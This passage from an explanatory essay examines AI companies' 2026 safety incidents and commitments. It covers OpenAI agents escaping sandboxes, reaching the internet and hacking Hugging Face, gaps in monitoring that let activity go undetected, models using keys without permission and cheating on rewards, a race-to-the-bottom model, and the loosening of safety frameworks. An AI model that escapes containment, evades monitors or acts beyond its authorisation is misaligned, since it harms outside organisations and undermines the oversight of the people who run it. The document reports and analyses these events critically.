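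Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, reconstructs the response from OpenAI's incident report. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone was investigating three minutes later. An automatic shutdown failed to end the run, and staff were then confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the response took five times as long as the rule allowed. Detection had improved greatly since July, but authority to stop a run was still a weak point.

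Before the run, OpenAI had written a safety case, an argument for why the work could go ahead safely. As quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second only partly true. The monitoring software had underrated some other internet requests, sometimes counting an attempt as a failure when a model reached an outside service but got nothing useful back. People who rated the lucky manager of a flawed space mission made the similar mistake of judging the event by how it ended. OpenAI had also set up a separate detector for unusual traffic but configured it to exclude the environment where this run took place, so it could not have found the problem, just as the scanner used on the 787's batteries was too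 coarse to show their defects.

OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried harder to break its own defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the escape was the first the company had acknowledged since announcing new safeguards in August, and concludes that they were not enough.

### Eleven days later

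OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults they had used, and said they had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

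OpenAI's most important change was to train its most capable models with no internet access. After the July incident, it had reduced the outside connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found faults in almost every one of these services. Removing the connection resembles the move to remote control at Los Alamos, because it does not depend on anyone judging the model's intentions correctly. But it is easier to defeat than distance, because a software barrier can have unknown faults, and the agents had escaped from some of those barriers too. OpenAI plans to lift the ban when its safeguards improve, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe what improvement would be enough.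 Without a standard set in advance, the people who decide will be under pressure to end the delay.

OpenAI decided for itself that it was ready to restart training, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. Yet in September it had argued that decisions about advancing AI must rest on evidence outsiders "can examine for themselves," according to Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026). In a separate review, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several faults in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the faults affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified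 the fixes.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that few outsiders know its systems well enough to test them, though Boeing could have made the same argument about the 737 MAX.

### Comparison with the earlier cases

Structural secrecy is the explanation best supported by OpenAI's record. As at Chernobyl, people in one part of the organisation knew something that decision-makers elsewhere did not. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists other incidents that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, about when the team saw the message board. In one, a model used somebody's access key without permission. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. The published record does not show whether the people who restarted the hacking tests in July knew about these incidents.

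Normalisation of deviance is plausible but unproven. Eight weeks is short compared with the four years in which NASA accepted burned seals, and nobody has shown that staff came to consider escapes acceptable. It is more plausible that they came to accept cheating in general. OpenAI's researchers had known for a decade that models find unintended ways to earn rewards. Most of this cheating is harmless, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and some shortcuts are desirable. A model that cheats by leaving its sandbox could therefore look like a slightly worse case of something familiar. OpenAI later reviewed one training run behind the main model and found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on. Establishing normalisation, however, would require records of the discussions in which staff decided what to tolerate.

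OpenAI's 5 July response also resembles NASA's in 1983, when NASA repaired a shuttle's foam damage without addressing the cause. OpenAI went further by fixing the fault that had given agents control of the service, but it did not address the behaviour that had led them to look for such a fault.

There is no direct evidence that production pressure influenced the June advice or the restart on 7 July, although the restart was quick, coming within two days of such a serious finding. OpenAI's response to the September escape is evidence against escalation of commitment. It abandoned the training run involved and prepared to start a new one, which is hard to explain if sunk costs were driving its decisions. It had good reason to abandon the run, because the model had behaved this way even though the training already penalised such behaviour.

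Outsiders certainly bore some of the losses. Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in and repair the damage, and by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Nobody has published a total for these losses, so they cannot be compared with what OpenAI lost through delays and legal trouble. OpenAI found most of these cases only because it searched its old records after July. Before then, it appeared to have had fewer incidents partly because nobody had looked for them, as with undetected laboratory infections.

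Other companies had a chance to learn from this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us." Airlines treat each other's crashes this way. Perez's statement is evidence of an intention, but it is too early to tell whether companies will act on it.

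The largest gap in the evidence concerns motives. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the late-May sighting and the advice of 27 June. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, three researchers worked for six days, and their report focuses on the agents' behaviour. Vaughan based her verdict on *Challenger* on a large archive of internal documents, whereas the evidence on OpenAI is mainly the company's own account. Better evidence may appear, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

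### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw 12 of them before resigning in autumn 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson argued that the company's safety culture was broken. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, in Tom's Hardware, summarises Robinson as saying that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge, which practically guarantees failures. Robinson wanted frontier AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not lead to disaster. In passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Robinson recalled never meeting a colleague in three and a half years at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns.

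OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). The two pauses support that reply, but they also support Robinson's criticism, because OpenAI made both after something had escaped. Joshua Achiam, until recently OpenAI's chief futurist, said the core of the criticism was correct but thought the company's practices had been adequate for the weaker models of 2025.

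Aviation experts could help with some of the weaknesses seen in 2026, such as unclear authority to stop work and reports that never reached the right people. But their industry learned what to look for from millions of flights, and AI companies have no comparable experience. Robinson seems to accept this, having also called in the essay for new science before companies build much more capable systems. In an interview, Robinson called alignment a science problem because "we don't know how" to solve it. By contrast, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says preventing containment failures is "as simple as engineering." Huang wants companies to find the cause, fix it and spend far more on checking their work.

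They are partly talking about different problems. One is cutting off a model's internet access, which is an engineering task and may work even if the model behaves badly. The other is getting a model to stay within its limits when it could leave, which is much less understood, as the September escape suggests. A company that can solve only the first problem has to keep its most capable models isolated, but customers pay for agents that can act in the world.

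Robinson's testimony is one person's account, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. If the most worried people leave, less worried colleagues also end up deciding whether to continue, much as physicists who had so far been unharmed did at Los Alamos. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, for reasons that were not always public.

### Learning by releasing

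Robinson also criticised iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and correcting problems as use reveals them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the idea. Brundage still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but objects to their releasing products with flaws they already know about, because this speeds up sales without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed, calling iterative deployment a massive success. Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned that from the process.

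In July, OpenAI described an internal test in which a model used only within the company was told to post its results to a staff chat service, but got around its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused the model, built new tests and safeguards based on its failures, and restored limited access. In a statement quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, the company argued that tests before deployment are essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss." Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the pause and the company's openness, but objected that such safeguards make incidents rarer but leave a model that will still break its restrictions whenever it can.

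The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for iterative deployment. It was survivable, but OpenAI did not notice it in time. It also did not follow a release, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a cautious release schedule would not have prevented the harm. Iterative deployment limits danger only while the danger comes mainly from customers' use, and a model that can do damage during training or testing is dangerous well before release.

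### Normal accidents, or borrowed time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a less alarming way to interpret such incidents. They expect AI to cause accidents, as other technologies do, and think much of the remedy lies in safeguards around the model, such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. They also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make commercial sense.

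The essay predates the Hugging Face break-in, but some of OpenAI's findings fit its argument well. When the company reran the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. So the same model can be far safer in a better-designed setting. The market argument fits less well, since no customers were using the research prototype and so none could have switched to a competitor. The agents also defeated controls of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, though OpenAI had left several others switched off.

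The security researcher Johann Rehberger is more worried about agents that companies have already released. These agents read web pages, emails and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Rehberger argues that companies let agents take consequential actions based on output they cannot trust. Usually nothing goes wrong, so people relax, drop human checks and start to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

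By the rule of three, if an agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a damaging attack, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per task, or about one attack every three days for a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day. Even that limit assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, which may be wrong because attackers choose their targets. They may not yet have had a good enough reason to try, and once one of them finds a trick that works, they can use it thousands of times in an afternoon.

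Rehberger draws an analogy with Vaughan's history of the space shuttle but does not measure how many companies have dropped their checks. Some may have sensibly decided that the time an agent saves is worth an occasional loss. The Hugging Face break-in is not conclusive either, because no human attacker was directing those agents. A company can get better evidence by paying people to attack its own agents and counting how often they succeed.

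## AI safety commitments under competition

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times after a model had escaped. AI companies adopt safety frameworks partly so that they will act sooner. These are published policies that state which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or delaying a release. A framework resembles a stopping rule, except that the company can rewrite it without anyone else's agreement. A company with a strict framework may also fall behind rivals with looser ones, which gives it a reason to rewrite its own.

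### A race between two companies

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competitors would cut safety if being first mattered enough. In their model, each company is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the company with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a caution of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

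Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither knows its own capability or the other's. A company that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. It gets nothing if there is a disaster, and nothing if its rival wins, because in this example each company thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If A and B are both fully cautious, each wins half the time and nobody causes a disaster. But if A cuts its caution to 0.9 while B does not, A's chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Although A's AI would be safe only 90% of the time, its average payoff would still rise from 0.5 to about 0.54. B can reason the same way, and once B has cut its caution too, A has a reason to cut again.

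They stop when another cut would cost as much as it gains. A small cut of size ε raises a company's chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the highest possible capability. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the companies' level of caution and e, between 0 and 1, measures how much each minds a rival's success. The cut also makes the company's own AI more dangerous, which matters in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, where n is the number of companies. The two effects are equal when se/µ = 1/n, so

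s = µ/(en)

If this comes to 1 or more, the companies are fully cautious. In the example it comes to 1/(1 × 2), or 0.5.

| A's caution | B's caution | A's chance of winning | A's average payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 | 59.5% | 0.54 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 44% |

Both companies would be better off if both were fully cautious. But if A alone returns to full caution, it halves its payoff and reduces the chance of disaster only from 50% to 44%, because its less careful rival usually wins. In the earlier example of a virus laboratory, the organisation took too much risk because other people would bear most of the harm. Here, neither company gains from a disaster, but they still end up with a 50% chance of one.

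The danger grows with the number of competitors. Five companies would settle at a caution of 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. The danger shrinks if companies mind less about losing, and with e at 0.5, the two companies would be fully cautious. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each company learns how capable it is, because a company that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up.

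### What the race leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple. They give every company the same attitude to its rivals, and they assume that companies go straight to their final level of caution instead of reacting to each other over time. The model also covers only one race, with one winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from each other's accidents. It has no regulators, and no customers who might prefer a safer product.

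Caution can help a company compete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this strategy, but his account is plausible because recruits are scarce in AI.

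The model also assumes that nobody can make a binding promise. Suppose A could commit to full caution and B believed it. B would then do best with a caution of about 0.82, because a modest cut in caution would be enough for it to win two thirds of the time. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 12%, and A's payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. In a race between two companies, a company can therefore gain by promising full caution even if its rival promises nothing. With five companies, the same promise from one would lower the chance of disaster only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four would still be racing each other.

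### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It promised to pause if it could not meet its own requirements, whatever its rivals were doing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version without the promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

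Anthropic gave its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), although that announcement never mentions the promise to pause. One reason was that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

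Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and it cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for its most dangerous future models, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

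The point about impossible safeguards is the strongest. A company that promises to pause until it has done something impossible has promised to stop for good, and its absence might reduce the danger very little while several rivals are still racing. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason for dropping the promise. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a company can treat it as dangerous until there is better evidence, which Anthropic says it did when it introduced its stricter safeguards. Anthropic could also have looked for triggers that are easier to measure.

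The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must publish a safety roadmap and will grade itself on the goals, but it does not treat them as "hard commitments". It must also report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review. People outside the company should therefore learn more about the danger than before, but they have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop because of it.

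Some critics object to the approach as a whole. Barkett and colleagues point out that the companies bound by such policies also write and enforce them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic makes other companies race by racing to lead the industry so that it can influence them. That is a bad trade-off if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

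### How safety frameworks changed

Anthropic is not the only company to have loosened its framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu counted a change only if it affected the substance, such as who had to act, what would trigger the action, or whether the company "will" or only "may" do something.

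Companies weakened, removed or moved 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance. Zhu counted commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened, but excluding them lowers the figure only to 70%. In its February revision, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments and strengthened four.

Companies also added 173 commitments, which Zhu counted separately. A third of them were in a single revision by Meta, and 26 were in Anthropic's. If every addition were counted as strengthening a framework, the share of changes that loosened one would fall to 48%. Neither percentage measures safety, because every commitment counts equally, and a new promise to publish a report may not make up for the loss of a promise to stop.

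Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned about the changes from the company's own account of the revision, such as a blog post or a list of changes. Companies published accounts for eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 changes, including additions. For 64% of these changes, readers could not have learned from the account what had changed and in which direction. Companies named the kind of commitment affected for some of them, but did not mention 30% of the changes at all. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

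A small edit to Google DeepMind's framework made one of its danger thresholds much harder to check, although the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new one refers only to acceleration "from historical rates".

Zhu counts the end of Anthropic's pause promise as disclosed, because the company explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made alone. But Anthropic did not fully disclose 58 of the 86 changes in that revision. One of those 58 ended a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, showing every edit, but not of this one, the largest.

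Structural secrecy could explain some of these gaps, because the people who write the list of changes know what they meant to change and may overlook the rest. But structural secrecy does not explain why companies failed to fully disclose 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment but only 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu thinks a better explanation is that organisations describe what they have added more readily than what they have relaxed, perhaps without intending to mislead anyone.

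The finding about the direction of changes is more secure than the disclosure rates. Coding by versions of Claude closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less closely on whether an account had disclosed the change. These models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and nobody except Zhu judged the changes independently. Claude is a product of one of the companies in the study. Nobody has done the same count for another industry, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

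New laws have not obviously helped. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI companies to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks. The share of changes not fully disclosed was 60% before that date and 67% after, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. A company can comply by explaining why it revised its framework, without listing what it revised. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

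### Learning or normalisation?

A company that loosens its safety framework may be normalising deviance, or it may have learned which precautions are useful. Barkett and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by what prompts the revisions, which should be new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalising deviance.

Barkett and colleagues also expect frameworks to become more permissive under normalisation and their thresholds to become clearer or stricter under learning. Zhu's 75% seems to support normalisation, but the direction of change alone cannot show which process is at work. A company may have good reason to drop a test after learning that it does not measure what it was supposed to measure. The first frameworks were also guesses about systems that did not exist yet, so some of their promises were bound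 to be impractical. Competition can also lead a company to add commitments if recruits and customers want them.

Anthropic's reasons for its February revision included unclear biology results, which were new safety information, and worry about acting alone, which was about competition and politics. The revision would therefore count as learning or as normalisation, depending on which reason mattered most to the people who approved it.

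The dates of revisions are not much easier to interpret. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's rivals together release 12 major models a year. A revision at a random time would then have about a 63% chance of coming within a month after a release. Zhu found 19 revisions, so about 12 would seem to follow a release by chance, and only 16 or more would be good evidence of a link.

A few clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks make a company's precautions depend on its rivals. According to Zhu, OpenAI's current framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that holding back a model that helps people make weapons may prevent little harm if a rival has already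 released a similar one. But if every company has such a clause, one careless release could lower precautions across the industry without any new evidence that they were unnecessary.

These clauses are the best evidence that normalisation could happen, but they do not show that it has, because a company might never use them. Barkett and colleagues accept that the histories of these policies are consistent with both explanations, and that the full evidence for normalisation usually appears only after a disaster.

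### Calls to slow down

Employees of AI companies have warned the public about the danger, which would be unlikely if the companies had steadily come to accept it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that progress. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

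The official who waived a safety rule for the space shuttle's boosters remembered them as one of the least worrying parts of the programme. The people who signed this statement clearly do not see AI that way. But signing required little of them, and they asked for the ability to slow down later without asking anyone to do so now. They also wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, which is the problem the race model describes.

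Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training later that summer. Some people in the industry credited the statement for the pauses, but OpenAI's also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it's hard to know which mattered more. The OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

Anthropic came closer to doing that on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional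 employees to safety work and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up half of it. The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

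Anthropic had no accident of its own to respond to in November, but the industry had just had a series of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already given two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. METR also reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By Barkett and colleagues' test, the delay looks like learning, because it followed new information about safety and went against the company's competitive interest.

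Critics had doubted that Anthropic was sincere about slowing down. When it earlier proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Amodei probably wanted to continue at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against this. So is an example from Amodei, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

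In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but in November it chose to delay even though its rivals had not. The delay shows that competition does not always stop a company from slowing down, but it does not replace a stopping rule set in advance. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. Outsiders may be better able to judge that decision than before, because in September Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and they have begun work. Amodei has also called for laws that would let regulators block both Anthropic and its rivals from training dangerous models.

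### Where the comparison with NASA and Boeing fails

Barkett and colleagues base their argument on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended badly, so Perrow's objection to studying only failures applies to them. The three organisations also faced different kinds of pressure. NASA was struggling to keep to its own launch schedule, while Boeing was responding to Airbus's announcement of the A320neo. Boeing modified the 737 because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The race between AI companies is more like Boeing's situation than NASA's.

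AI companies also discuss the dangers of their work far more openly than NASA did. NASA's engineers argued about the O-rings mostly in internal memos and meetings, whereas Amodei publishes essays about how AI could go wrong. Outsiders can therefore object, sue or pass laws before an accident happens. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk does not prevent normalisation if the organisation stays the same. They add that talking about safety has become part of some companies' commercial identity. A costly delay is therefore better evidence of a company's attitude to safety than an essay or a signed statement.

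Failures are harder to observe in AI than on the shuttle. NASA's engineers could take a booster apart and measure how many thousandths of an inch the gas had burned away, but an AI company may not know that anything has gone wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic learned Claude had hacked three organisations only after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May.

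A company that has not noticed its model's behaviour cannot have come to accept it as normal, and needs better monitoring more than a change of culture. When a standard is vague, as it is for AI that speeds up research, it is also unclear what counts as departing from it.

AI systems also change much faster than the machines in the earlier cases. NASA flew essentially the same booster joint 24 times before the *Challenger* disaster, which gave people years to get used to the damage. An AI company may replace a model within months, so its staff have less time to get used to any particular fault, but also less time to study it. A good record with one model is also weaker evidence about the next. Staff could still get used to a practice that continues from one model to the next, such as releasing models before safety tests have given clear results.
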